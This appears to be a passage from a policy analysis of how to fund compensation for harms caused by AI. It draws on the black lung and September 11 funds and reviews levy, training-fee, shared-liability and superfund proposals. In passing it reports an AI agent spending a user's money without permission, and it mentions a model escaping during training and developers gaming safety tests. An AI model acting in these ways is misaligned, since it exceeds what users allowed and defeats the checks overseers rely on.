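| Received a decision before February 25, 2019 | 100% |
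| Filed by February 1, but received a decision on or after February 25 | 50% |
| Filed on or after February 2 | 30% |

Two people with the same cancer could therefore receive very different amounts if one had filed a day later or waited longer for a decision. Bhattacharyya had earlier said that any cuts would spare people who had already filed, but sparing them would have left even less for everyone who filed later. She apologized for "making a promise I could not keep", as quoted in *VCF funding crisis*, a page on a website for claimants.

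If the fund had paid everyone the same share from 2011 onwards, each person would have received about 61% of a full award ($7.375 billion divided by $12 billion). It would have had to withhold 39% of each award from people who were already ill, based on a forecast of how many others would get cancer. Paying the early claims in full was kinder at the time, but it left the shortage to people who couldn't have filed sooner because they weren't sick yet.

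Congress ended the cuts within months. A law signed on July 29, 2019 moved the filing deadline from December 2020 to October 2090 and provided whatever money the fund needs to pay approved claims (Bhattacharyya, 2019, *A Message from Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya*). By early September the fund had restored the $193.7 million it had cut from awards (Bhattacharyya, 2019, *Message from Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya*). The bill that the House passed also exempted this spending from budget rules that would have required Congress to offset it, so future taxpayers are likely to bear much of the cost.

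### Who paid for each shortage

| | Black lung fund: borrowing | September 11 fund: pro-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Early claimants | Paid in full | Paid in full |
| Late claimants | Paid in full, though the debt has helped to block higher benefits | Faced cuts of 50% or 70% until Congress stepped in |
| Contributors | Pay a higher coal tax, partly for diseases that other companies caused | None |
| Taxpayers | Canceled about $6.5 billion of debt and still lend more each year | Have paid for everything, without a fixed limit since 2019 |

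Borrowing was better for claimants while the shortage lasted, because it let the fund keep paying disabled miners who couldn't wait for coal sales to recover. Borrowing suits a fund whose income will later exceed its costs by enough to repay the loan. The black lung fund never had such a surplus, and it could keep borrowing only because its lender was the federal government. A private lender would probably have stopped lending long ago, and an AI fund that couldn't borrow from the Treasury would have to cut awards once private lenders refused.

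The black lung fund's debt also made it easier for Congress to put off a decision. The fund was short of money from its first full year, but Congress took nearly 30 years to cancel any of the principal. The September 11 cuts fell on identifiable sick people, including firefighters, and Congress replaced the money in about five months. Few groups have as much public sympathy as the people who responded to the attacks, so this case is weak evidence that pro-rating usually leads to a rescue. Someone who became ill after relying on a chatbot's medical advice might wait much longer for Congress to act.

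### Charging AI developers for harm that appears later

Demand for AI is growing, but a levy can lose its base without a collapse like coal's if developers move abroad or customers switch to models that the law doesn't reach. Although coal mines can't move, about 14% of American coal escaped the tax in the first nine months of 2022 because companies exported it.

Suppose an AI fund owes $300 million a year in lifelong care and charges developers 1% of their $30 billion in revenue. If 40% of that revenue moves beyond the levy's reach, the rate must rise to 1.67% to raise the same amount, which gives the remaining developers more reason to move theirs too. An adjustable levy, like the one Congress rejected for coal, would help with small losses of revenue but could make a large loss worse.

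A developer that covers its own claims through a captive insurer, as OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered, would be much like a self-insured coal company. If it went bankrupt owing $1 billion and had posted 3% of that as collateral, the fund would have to cover the remaining $970 million. Rules that make surviving AI companies pay for a failed one would spread this debt without reducing it. The law could instead require developers to post collateral while they can still raise money easily, with an independent actuary updating the amount every year.

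The levy also has to pay for injuries that nobody has reported yet. Suppose each year's use of AI causes $500 million of injuries, and people claim for them evenly over ten years, starting in the year they are injured. A levy that matched each year's claims would raise only $50 million in the first year, but after ten years the fund would owe $2.25 billion to people who had not yet claimed and would have nothing set aside for them. If the industry then shrank as coal did, those people would depend on taxpayers. A levy of $500 million a year from the start would build up that $2.25 billion over the ten years, ignoring interest.

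Even a careful estimate of late claims can be wrong, as the September 11 fund's was. If an AI fund's administrators were unsure of their estimate, they could pay early claimants' medical bills and lost income in full but hold back part of the compensation for pain and suffering. They could pay the rest, with interest, once the number of late claims was clearer.

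## Proposals to collect money from AI developers in advance

The coal tax that financed the black lung fund was too low from the start, even though the government had already paid miners' benefits for several years. Anyone setting a levy on AI developers would have far less evidence to work from. The proposals so far differ in how they would estimate the risk, what they would charge for and, most importantly for victims, whether the money would be set aside.

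### Guarantee schemes for harms that courts cannot assign

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes an early design called AI guarantee schemes, modeled on the funds that protect bank depositors, insurance policyholders and investors when a financial company fails. A scheme would pay people whose lawsuits had little chance of success or would cost too much, and would leave other cases to the courts.

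The main concern is foreseeability. Defendants are generally liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems fail in ways nobody would guess. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using wolf pictures that all had snow in the background. The system learned to look for snow, so it labeled huskies in snow as wolves. If a medical system made a similar mistake, an injured patient might be unable to show that the designers should have expected it.

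This gap narrows as cases accumulate. In 2020 a company could have argued that nobody would expect a chatbot to encourage a suicide, but that argument is much harder to make after dozens of lawsuits. The schemes would therefore tend to cover new kinds of harm, which are also the hardest to price.

In each sector, such as health care or finance, an existing regulator would run a separate scheme. Every AI company in the sector would have to join, because the safest companies might opt out of a voluntary scheme and leave it to the riskiest. Riskier companies would pay more, and neither taxpayers nor users would contribute. A claimant who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

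Dividing the money by sector can leave victims in one sector underpaid while other sectors' funds go unused. If ten sectors each had a fund of $500 million and a fault in a medical system caused $2 billion of injuries, the medical fund could pay only 25% of the claims, whereas a single $5 billion fund could pay them in full. But if a fault in a general-purpose model caused $2 billion of injuries in every sector, victims would get 25% under either design.

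Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggest basing contributions on factors such as the awards that victims could win in court. This is awkward for a scheme that covers people who would probably lose their cases, because its actuaries would have to estimate what a judge would award if someone were liable.

Proponents of pre-funding argue that it makes the promise to pay more credible and leaves less for the government to cover. They also expect companies to see it as fairer and to accept risk-based charges more readily. Charging contributors after an event adds to their difficulties when they may already be in trouble.

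Proponents of advance funding acknowledge several drawbacks. Contributors may pay too much, because nobody knows whether the event will happen. It can be hard to keep the fund at a sensible size, and pre-funding can cost more to run. Developers who have already paid for their accidents may also take less care to avoid them.

### Was a crisis that could empty the fund so unlikely?

Erdélyi and Erdélyi called a crisis large enough to deplete such a fund "a highly remote possibility" for AI. They concluded that a scheme probably wouldn't need post-event assessments, even as a supplement, though they said this could change as the technology developed.

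*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that many AI experts believe frontier systems could soon cause major catastrophes, although there is little consensus. Lawfare warns that an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure could be more destructive than Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the largest developers to publish how they assess the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

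None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely, and Tran notes that experts still dispute how probable one is and how it would happen. But post-event assessments would still be necessary even if the probability were small. Fund B's disaster is unlikely in any given year, but if it happened after ten years of saving, the fund would still be $90 billion short.

The financial schemes that Erdélyi and Erdélyi copied usually have government backing, and some, like US deposit insurance, can also charge contributors after a crisis. Their AI fund would have no government backing and no power to collect more money after a disaster, so victims of a very large one could claim only what the fund had already saved.

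### A fee for each large training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, starts from the opposite expectation, that AI will sooner or later pose risks too large for private insurers. The proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program would make the government the insurer and require large developers to take part. It would work as follows:

1. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, estimates how much harm each of several possible disasters would cause.
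2. At regular intervals, perhaps yearly, independent experts and developers estimate how likely each disaster is for models of different sizes.
3. The government uses their answers to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
4. A developer pays a fee for each training run above a certain size. It cannot train a new frontier model unless it took part in the latest survey.
5. If a disaster happens, the government covers the developer's liability for it.

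The fee would rise with "effective compute", which is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If methods became five times as efficient, a run of 10²⁶ operations would count as 5 × 10²⁶. Without this adjustment, developers could train more capable models every year for the same fee.

Suppose the agency expects a disaster to cost $100 billion, and the survey estimates the chance that a model will cause it at 1 in 10,000 if the model is trained with 10²⁶ units of effective compute and 1 in 1,000 if it is trained with 10²⁷. Fees equal to the expected harm would be $10 million for the smaller training run and $100 million for the larger. Ten of the larger runs a year would raise $1 billion, the same as Fund B's levy.

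Trout criticizes the fee that the US government once charged nuclear operators for its indemnity because it depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators could not lower it by running the plant more safely. A fee based only on effective compute would have the same flaw, since careful and careless developers would pay the same for runs of the same size. Trout mentions "individualized" fees, which could solve this, but the sample survey question covers only the amount of compute. To set fees that reflect each developer's safety practices, the experts would have to know those practices.

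### Paying experts for honest answers

Trout expects a survey to be cheaper than government inspections and to draw on more private information. Developers could report the level of risk their private information suggests without revealing the information itself, but they would have a reason to understate the risk.

The proposed remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share.

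In this simplified example, 100 experts say whether a model has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and each point is worth $1,000:

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 15% | 30% | 0.69 | $690 |
| No | 85% | 70% | −0.19 | −$190 |

The full method uses a geometric average and also rewards accurate predictions. In practice, the agency would probably add a flat fee so that nobody lost money by taking part.

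The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect that view to be more common than a skeptic would expect it to be. They will therefore expect the group to underestimate how common their view is, so their honest answer is the one most likely to earn a bonus. This works only if they expect enough of the others to answer honestly.

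An honest answer can still be wrong. In the example, the "yes" group earns its bonus whatever the true risk is, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check the answers against.

The agency also has to combine the experts' estimates into one number. If 90 experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000 and 10 put it at 1 in 100, a fee based on the median would be $10 million and a fee based on the mean would be $109 million. The choice of average would affect the fee more than most developers' efforts to reduce risk.

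Respondents could also collude. Suppose 30 of the 100 secretly agree to choose a very low estimate that respondents on average expected only 5% to choose. Their answer scores ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79, so each of them earns $1,790, more than twice the bonus in the table. The developers among them would also pay a lower fee.

A developer might also lie on its own. If its fee is $100 million and depends on the average of 100 similar answers, changing its own answer to zero saves it about $1 million, so a bonus of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter. Trout suggests making the bonuses much larger, or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. But if its answer affected only its rivals' fees, the developer would have a reason to exaggerate the risk. Trout sees this as an advantage because it would tempt developers to break any agreement to give low estimates, but it could also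 push everyone's fees too high.

The other safeguards are heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a large majority of independent experts. The rules would bar participants from running their own surveys shortly beforehand, because the method needs them to predict other people's answers from their own knowledge. Outsiders could still publish surveys of AI researchers, as they already do. Trout says the available studies of the method fit the theory, but that the method needs more testing.

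### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would spend the money collected from developers on AI programs that benefit the public, whereas most compensation funds would save it for claims. It would mainly fund research that helps developers make their models safer, which would lower their fees. Each company tends to spend too little on safety research because it also helps competitors who didn't pay for it.

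Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money according to a formula called quadratic financing. The formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum. The table compares two projects that each attract $4 million from developers.

| | One developer gives $4 million | Four developers give $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots (in $ millions) | √4 = 2 | √1 + √1 + √1 + √1 = 4 |
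| Total funding | 2² = $4 million | 4² = $16 million |
| Government's share | nothing | $12 million |

The second project gets more because four companies were willing to pay for it, which suggests that its results would be widely useful. But a single developer could get the same $12 million by secretly sending its money through four partner institutes. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, they could also easily agree to support one another's projects. The scheme would need auditors to prevent both.

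Trout argues that projects would need little other vetting, because developers would favor the research most likely to reduce their fees. This could work well for methods that make models safer, but it would probably do less to support research that might reveal new dangers and raise the fees. The government should therefore keep some of the money to fund that research directly.

### Prevention or a reserve?

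The best argument for prevention is that some disasters would be too large to compensate. If an AI system killed most of the population, no reserve would help. Trout points out that governments could not pay for such harm either.

For a $100 billion disaster, the choice between compensation and research is closer. Ten years of Fund B's levy would pay only 10% of victims' claims. If the first year's $1 billion went to research instead, and permanently cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, matching the amount spent after ten years. But nobody could measure such a small change in risk, and ten years of research might achieve much more or nothing.

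If the disaster happened anyway, victims would depend entirely on the government. They might still do better than with a partly filled fund, because the government can borrow far more easily, but only if the law required it to pay, as the 1957 nuclear indemnity did. A trust like the one that protected Wisconsin's medical injury fund would be little use to them because it would hold no money.

Trout argues that governments already bear this risk because they cannot credibly refuse to help after a major disaster, and that charging developers in advance can reduce governments' exposure. That is a good reason to collect fees, but it doesn't determine how to use them. If the research failed, taxpayers would owe the full $100 billion, with no savings to offset it.

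A compromise would be to save a fifth of the fees for immediate relief. After ten years, the fund would hold $2 billion, and the other $8 billion could go to research. The fund could then give a million victims $2,000 each while Congress arranged the rest of their compensation. Trout has since supported a mutual owned by developers, which would keep money for claims.

Trout recommends an expiry date for the program so that private companies eventually take more responsibility. But a model trained in the program's last year could cause a disaster several years later, so the government's promise should last as long as people use the models that developers paid to cover.

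### A pilot fund and New York's assessment

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, suggests testing an industry-funded, no-fault scheme on narrow problems caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In February 2025, for example, an OpenAI agent called Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. A pilot could cover unauthorized transactions above a minimum amount and pay a fixed amount for each type of harm.

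A pilot would suit routine claims. Bank records show what the agent spent, so causation is usually much easier to establish than in a case of psychological injury. Managers could also use each claim to help set the next year's levy, and Haykel wants a federal incident-reporting program to supply more data. But data on thousands of mistaken purchases would be of little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack.

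Haykel points to the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund as a model for keeping developers careful, because it can pay victims first and then recover the money from the company responsible. A similar fund for AI could not recover its money from a bankrupt developer, so it would need enough to absorb some losses.

New York is closer to collecting money from frontier developers, but the money will fund its regulator rather than compensate victims. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives January 1, 2027 as the date from which the largest developers will have to pay a share of the cost of running the RAISE Act. The act covers companies that have trained a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company that does not pay its share will be barred from developing or operating a frontier model in the state.

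A compensation levy could use the same list of companies. The act's provision for "pro rata shares" does not specify whether they depend on revenue, computing power or something else. That omission would matter far more for a levy of billions of dollars than it may for one that funds a government office.

Other plans would compete for the industry's money. Senator Sanders's proposed stock tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists proposals to spend AI companies' money on workers, infrastructure and the environment. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* adds uses from power grids to safety research. Faivre and Cen warn that tax revenue may never reach the people harmed unless the law reserves it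 for them.

The US Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, which might make a levy on AI developers easier to enact than new liability rules. Legislators would have to make sure the levy didn't pass without the rules for paying claims.

### What should the levy measure?

Under a levy on training compute, developers pay according to the scale of a model, whether or not it earns anything. They could avoid the levy by training abroad or by keeping each run just below the threshold. Faivre and Cen call size thresholds "brittle" because companies can restructure to avoid them. New York's law closes one gap by counting later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

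Brookings' *Future tax policy* argues that compute charges would discourage companies from building data centers, and compares them to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. This is a serious objection to a large tax meant to fund the government, but a compensation levy of $1 billion a year would be only about 0.25% of the industry's projected yearly spending on AI infrastructure.

Revenue is easier to audit, but companies can disguise it. A company that adds AI to a search engine or an office program can attribute most of the income to the older product. It could also split into several firms to stay below a revenue threshold. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) says that moving abroad would help less if the levy applied wherever customers used the AI, because the sales would still take place there. Taxing profits instead would work poorly, since a fast-growing developer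 may have none.

Basing payments on usage would tie them more closely to people's exposure to harm. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and that developers often bill for. At a rate of 10%, a customer's $1 bill would produce 10 cents of tax. Because developers might misreport their token counts, cloud companies would check them. If the first check failed, the cloud companies would apply a standard rate or inspect more deeply. However, some developers run their own cloud services and would in effect be checking themselves.

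Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging businesses from building on AI. A compensation levy should probably include business use too, because a company's AI system can injure people who never paid for it. A usage levy would also miss harm that happens before release, such as a model escaping during training.

In principle, assessed risk is the best basis for charging developers because it gives them a direct reason to be careful, but it is also the easiest to dispute. A government could assess risk with surveys like Trout's, or it could charge less for models that do well on safety tests. Faivre and Cen discuss the second option and warn that companies might learn to pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk.

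The choice of how to divide a levy matters most for open-weight developers, which release models that anyone can download and run. The table divides a $1 billion levy among three hypothetical developers. The open-weight developer earns little, and most people run its model on their own computers, where nobody can measure its use. Assessors consider the model risky because users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it.

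| Levy base | Market leader | Careful rival | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($30 billion, $9.9 billion, $0.1 billion) | $750 million | $247.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Metered usage (70%, 25%, 5%) | $700 million | $250 million | $50 million |
| Training compute (50%, 30%, 20%) | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| Assessed risk (40%, 10%, 50%) | $400 million | $100 million | $500 million |

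Under a revenue levy, the other two companies pay for nearly all the harm that the open-weight model causes. Under a compute or risk levy, the open-weight developer owes two to five times its annual revenue, so it would probably have to stop releasing models or find a wealthy sponsor. Faivre and Cen mention exempting open-weight models from taxes aimed at profits. In a compensation fund, an exemption would make more sense for small models than for ones that could help someone build a weapon.

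A legislature could combine these bases. A levy on revenue would suit routine claims, which tend to rise with sales, while a risk-based fee for each training run would suit catastrophic claims. The legislature could also charge cloud companies that earn money by hosting open-weight models. New York's law does not treat companies that only host other developers' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a levy that copied its definitions would miss them. A charge on hosts would not reach people who download a model to their own computers, so the training fee might be the only chance to collect money for harm they could cause.

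## Proposals to charge AI companies after a disaster

A charge made after a disaster can be based on the actual cost, while a levy set in advance depends on guesses about how large the disaster will be and whose model will cause it. Ben Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should pay the rest, with riskier companies paying more. American nuclear reactor owners already face a similar charge, but it is the same for every reactor.

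Friedman was a law student at the University of Pennsylvania when the proposal appeared. It would require a company to pay for harm caused by a rival's AI model, even one the company had never worked on. The Future of Life Institute's model bill is narrower, making developers jointly liable only if they contributed to the same AI model.

The scheme depends on ordinary liability law, because the rivals owe nothing until a court holds somebody liable. Friedman acknowledges that developers would have little reason to fear the charge if courts rarely found anyone liable.

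### How states pay the customers of failed insurers

Friedman bases the proposal on the insurance guaranty association. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, and the driver's insurer goes bankrupt before paying. The state's guaranty association pays the claim, up to a limit, and charges the cost to the other insurers doing business in the state.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators, publishes a template for these laws. NAIC's *Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Association Model Act* (2009) works as follows:

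1. A court finds an insurer insolvent and orders its liquidation.
2. The association takes over the unpaid claims, along with any that arise in the next 30 days. It pays injured workers' claims in full and most others up to $500,000 per claimant, but no punitive damages.
3. It bills the other insurers in proportion to their premiums in the state the year before. No insurer has to pay more than 2% of its premiums in any year.
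4. If the money falls short, claimants get part of what they are owed, and the rest when more comes in.
5. An insurer that would fall below its minimum capital can pay later, but may not pay dividends in the meantime. The others cover for it and get their money back when it pays.

Most states limit the yearly charge to 1% or 2% of premiums, according to the *2025 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Fund Statutes* (2025), a guide from NCIGF, the associations' national organization. Florida can add an emergency charge of 4%. New York has no limit and collects in advance, whenever its fund falls below $150 million. Many states pay no more than $300,000 or $500,000 on an ordinary claim, but NCIGF lists a limit of $5 million for Michigan.

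Insurers can recover much of what they pay. Depending on the state, they add a surcharge to customers' bills, build the cost into their prices or deduct it from their state taxes. About 20 states let insurers deduct at least part of the cost. An insurer in Alabama deducts 20% of the charge each year for five years. If it could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money, a $10 million charge costs it about $1.3 million, and the state's taxpayers bear the rest.

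An AI law that copied this deduction would undermine its own purpose. Friedman wants the risk of paying for a rival's mistakes to make developers monitor one another. They would have much less reason to do so if they could pass the cost to taxpayers.

Insurers also tend to leave more money behind when they fail, because regulators make them hold reserves against future claims and can step in before the money is gone. AI developers have no duty to hold such reserves, so if one failed, its rivals could face a larger bill.

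### Dividing a $100 billion bill

Suppose a disaster causes $100 billion of damage and the developer responsible can pay only $30 billion. Under ordinary liability law, victims would recover 30% of their losses. Shared residual liability would divide the remaining $70 billion among the other four developers, according to their risk scores.

The table shows what each of the four developers would owe if all could pay, and what each would owe if Developer C went bankrupt and paid nothing. In the last column, Developer D can raise only $15 billion. Each time, the law requires the companies that can still pay to cover the missing money.

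| Developer | Risk score | All four pay | C fails | C fails and D falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | $28 billion | $40 billion | $44 billion |
| C | 30 | $21 billion | nothing | nothing |
| D | 20 | $14 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| E | 10 | $7 billion | $10 billion | $11 billion |

D could have paid its original $14 billion, but C's failure adds $6 billion to its bill and bankrupts it too. Victims are then paid in full only if B can pay $44 billion for a disaster it didn't cause. If the law instead limited each company to its original share, D would survive, but C's failure would leave victims with 79% of what they are owed.

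The money could also take a long time to arrive. If the four companies had combined AI revenue of $150 billion a year, a limit of 2% of revenue would raise $3 billion a year, and victims would wait more than 23 years for the full $70 billion. Collecting it in seven years, about as long as the nuclear scheme allows, would require 6.7% of the companies' revenue each year.

Insurance would reduce the rivals' bill, because Friedman's scheme would apply only to losses above the responsible company's cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats about $20 billion as an amount insurers could feasibly cover in full or nearly so. If the developer in this example had bought that much cover, its rivals would owe $50 billion. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million would hardly reduce what they owe.

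Companies would have good reason to contest their risk scores. A company that lowered its score from 40 to 30, with the others unchanged, would save about $4.7 billion in this disaster. Friedman suggests approximating risk with a formula based on computing power, AI revenue and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The idea comes from the FDIC, which charges banks according to several measures of their finances and risk.

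But all three of Friedman's measures reflect size more than care, a flaw they share with Trout's fee for training runs. The formula would need to give credit for good safety practices, and someone would have to verify those practices.

### When should the other companies start paying?

Friedman considers four possible triggers. The table shows what the other developers would owe under each if the responsible company could pay $30 billion. The $20 billion and 80% thresholds are only illustrations.

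| Trigger | After a $25 billion disaster | After a $100 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The company has paid all it can | nothing | $70 billion |
| Damages pass $20 billion | $5 billion | $80 billion |
| The company has paid 80% of what it can | $1 billion | $76 billion |
| An official decides | depends on the decision | depends on the decision |

Waiting until the responsible company has nothing left takes the most from the company at fault and resembles how guaranty associations work. But victims might wait years for a court to work out how much the company could pay. A developer's wealth may consist largely of data centers, models and shares, and a disaster could make all of them hard to value or sell.

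A fixed trigger, which makes rivals pay only for damages above a set sum, is simpler but ignores how much the responsible company can afford. If the trigger were $20 billion, a developer that could afford $500 billion would still leave its rivals $80 billion of a $100 billion bill. A developer that could afford only $5 billion would leave victims $15 billion short before its rivals had to pay anything. Setting the trigger at a percentage of what the company can afford avoids both problems, but a court would still have to value the company. An official could act within days, but every developer would have billions of dollars at stake and would lobby over the decision.

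Friedman thinks it may sometimes be better to keep the responsible company in business. It might be close to a major advance in safety, or be the company best able to prevent further harm. If it failed, its staff and technology could end up at less scrupulous organizations, including foreign competitors.

This argument supports keeping the company's laboratories open more than it supports protecting its shareholders. PG&E went on supplying electricity while it was bankrupt, and a court could likewise hand an AI company to its creditors while the staff kept working. But researchers, unlike power lines, can leave, and many might do so during a long bankruptcy. An official would also struggle to tell whether a company was really close to a breakthrough or only said so to avoid bankruptcy.

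### Would developers become more reckless?

The obvious objection is that companies will take more risks if their rivals have to share the cost. Economists call this moral hazard.

The objection is weak if the responsible company must first pay everything it can. In the example, the company loses $30 billion with or without the scheme, so the scheme gives it no new financial reason of its own to be careful. The other triggers are more worrying because, after the $100 billion disaster, the company would keep $10 billion under the fixed trigger and $6 billion under the percentage trigger.

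Friedman has several answers to this. The law could treat the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible company had to repay over time. It could also deny that company government grants and "safe harbors" (legal protections for companies that follow certain rules). And a company that reduced its own risk would owe less when another company caused a disaster, but only if the scores reflect care as well as size.

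Friedman also points out that the judgment-proof problem is already a form of moral hazard, at victims' expense. Shared liability would move that cost to other developers, who can do more about it than future victims can. The more reckless they thought a competitor was, the more reason they would have to pressure it. Friedman therefore sees any remaining moral hazard as partly useful.

In an article on the economics of shared liability, Guttel raises the opposite concern, arguing that companies could spend too much on precautions however the law divides liability. An AI company might, for example, delay a useful medical system to remove a very small risk. That delay would do harm, but too little care seems the bigger danger when a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company can pay for.

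### Would rivals watch one another?

The safety measure in the earlier example costs $30 million a year and halves a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. A developer able to pay at most $30 billion would save only $15 million a year by adopting it, so it would have no financial reason to do so. The other four would together save $35 million a year, so they would gain even if they paid for the measure themselves.

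However, none of them would pay for it alone, and each would rather let the others pay. B would save $14 million a year, C $10.5 million, D $7 million and E $3.5 million.

Friedman expects developers to solve this by making agreements with each other. They could commit to safety practices and outside audits, or develop and share tools that keep a model's behavior in line with its developer's intentions. Under shared liability, a company would benefit when its competitors copied its safety tools, so it would have more reason to pay to develop them.

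Trout and colleagues also think residual liability would encourage the industry to police itself, by turning developers' shared reputation into a financial obligation. But a shared reputation has not stopped developers from racing one another. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners because it cannot trust the others to be careful. Saving $14 million a year would do little to stop a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue from cutting corners. If the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 100, B would save $140 million, which its managers might take more seriously.

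Monitoring a rival would also be difficult. B would need to know about D's unreleased models, test results and training methods to judge D's safety, and D has strong reasons to hide these from B. An independent auditor could examine them and publish only a grade. B might learn from the grade that D was dangerous, but could not make D change anything. The audit would also leave a written record that victims' lawyers could later request, so D might avoid examining its own safety too closely.

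State regulators examine insurers' finances and can take away their licenses, so guaranty associations depend less on insurers to supervise one another. An AI scheme would probably need a regulator with similar powers, which would make it less of a light-touch alternative to regulation than Friedman hopes.

Cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law. Friedman thinks courts would uphold genuine safety agreements, because judges would weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. The law could include an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A broad exemption would be risky, since an agreement to delay a dangerous model could also keep prices high. A narrower one could cover test results, safety tools and audits, but leave prices and release dates subject to antitrust law.

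Developers would also have a reason to keep newcomers out. If a startup with $1 billion owed $100 billion for harm caused by its model, the other developers could have to pay the remaining $99 billion. That risk would justify demanding strict safety standards, but the standards would also protect them from competition, and a regulator might struggle to tell whether they wanted safety or less competition. Under the NAIC model, the state decides who gets a license, and two members of the association's board must come from outside the insurance business. An AI scheme could copy both rules.

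An AI scheme would also have to decide whether to cover foreign developers. Guaranty associations cover only insurers licensed in the state. Under the same rule, an AI scheme would pay nothing to victims of an unlicensed foreign model. If it covered foreign models too, American developers would have to pay for harm caused by companies they could not inspect or expel.

With open-weight models, monitoring works only before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

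### Billing developers for public costs

Governments also have to pay for emergency services and rebuilding after a disaster. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) suggests that states should recover some of these costs from AI companies. British Columbia is already trying to do this in its lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but it has to prove that OpenAI was responsible. Frazier's proposal would instead let a state bill the whole industry.

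The idea comes from a Vermont law passed in 2024. It makes companies pay for climate damage if they have extracted or refined fossil fuels responsible for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases. They are liable for past emissions even if they broke no rules at the time, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. State of Vermont*. Each company owes a share of the state's costs, and Vermont plans to spend the money on projects that repair damage or prepare for future climate change.

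In Frazier's main example, AI contributes to a rise in cyberattacks, and developers pay for part of the state's recovery. Frazier would also charge large companies whose rapid use of AI put many people out of work, unless they had spent enough on helping those workers.

Unlike Friedman's scheme, a superfund wouldn't require a single company to be at fault, and companies could owe money even if none was bankrupt. But the money would go to the state, so someone who lost their savings in a cyberattack would benefit only if the state chose to spend some of it on victims.

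Frazier thinks dividing the bill between developers may be fairly easy, since a handful of companies make most of the leading models. Deciding how much of the damage to attribute to AI would be much harder. If a state spent $500 million recovering from cyberattacks, developers would owe $25 million if AI accounted for 5% of the damage and $200 million if it accounted for 40%. Frazier concedes it is "a big assumption" that a meaningful share of the attacks could be traced to AI.

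Frazier advised legislators to watch what happened to the climate laws, and the first major ruling went against New York's version. That law would have charged fossil fuel companies $75 billion over 25 years. Twenty-two states and several business groups sued, according to Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026). On August 31, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the state could not enforce what she called an "unusual and sweeping statute", Zraick reported in *Judge Strikes Down New York's Climate 'Superfund' Law* (2026).

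The judge held that the federal Clean Air Act bars New York from imposing liability for global emissions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). She also held that the state could not bill foreign producers, because foreign relations are a federal responsibility. She did not rule on the other constitutional objections, and the exact form of the final order was still undecided in early September, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026).

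Vermont's law faces two similar challenges, one from the Trump administration and one from business groups. The court heard arguments in March 2026 but had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act*. The New York decision doesn't bind the Vermont court, but the 2021 federal appeals court ruling it relied on does, because that court covers both states.

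An AI superfund might do better, because no federal AI law seems to override state law as the Clean Air Act did in the New York case. That could change if Congress passed a law that overrode state rules on AI liability. The ruling on foreign producers is a more immediate problem, since a state might be unable to collect from a foreign developer. States would probably face less legal risk if they charged only for harm within their borders and passed the law before the harm occurred. Frazier warned that charging companies for conduct that was legal at the time could violate their constitutional rights, and the New York ruling did not settle that question.

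### No money to take, but none to pay out

Charging AI companies after a disaster largely avoids the problem of idle money, because there is no surplus to argue about and no fund for a state to raid, as Wisconsin raided one.

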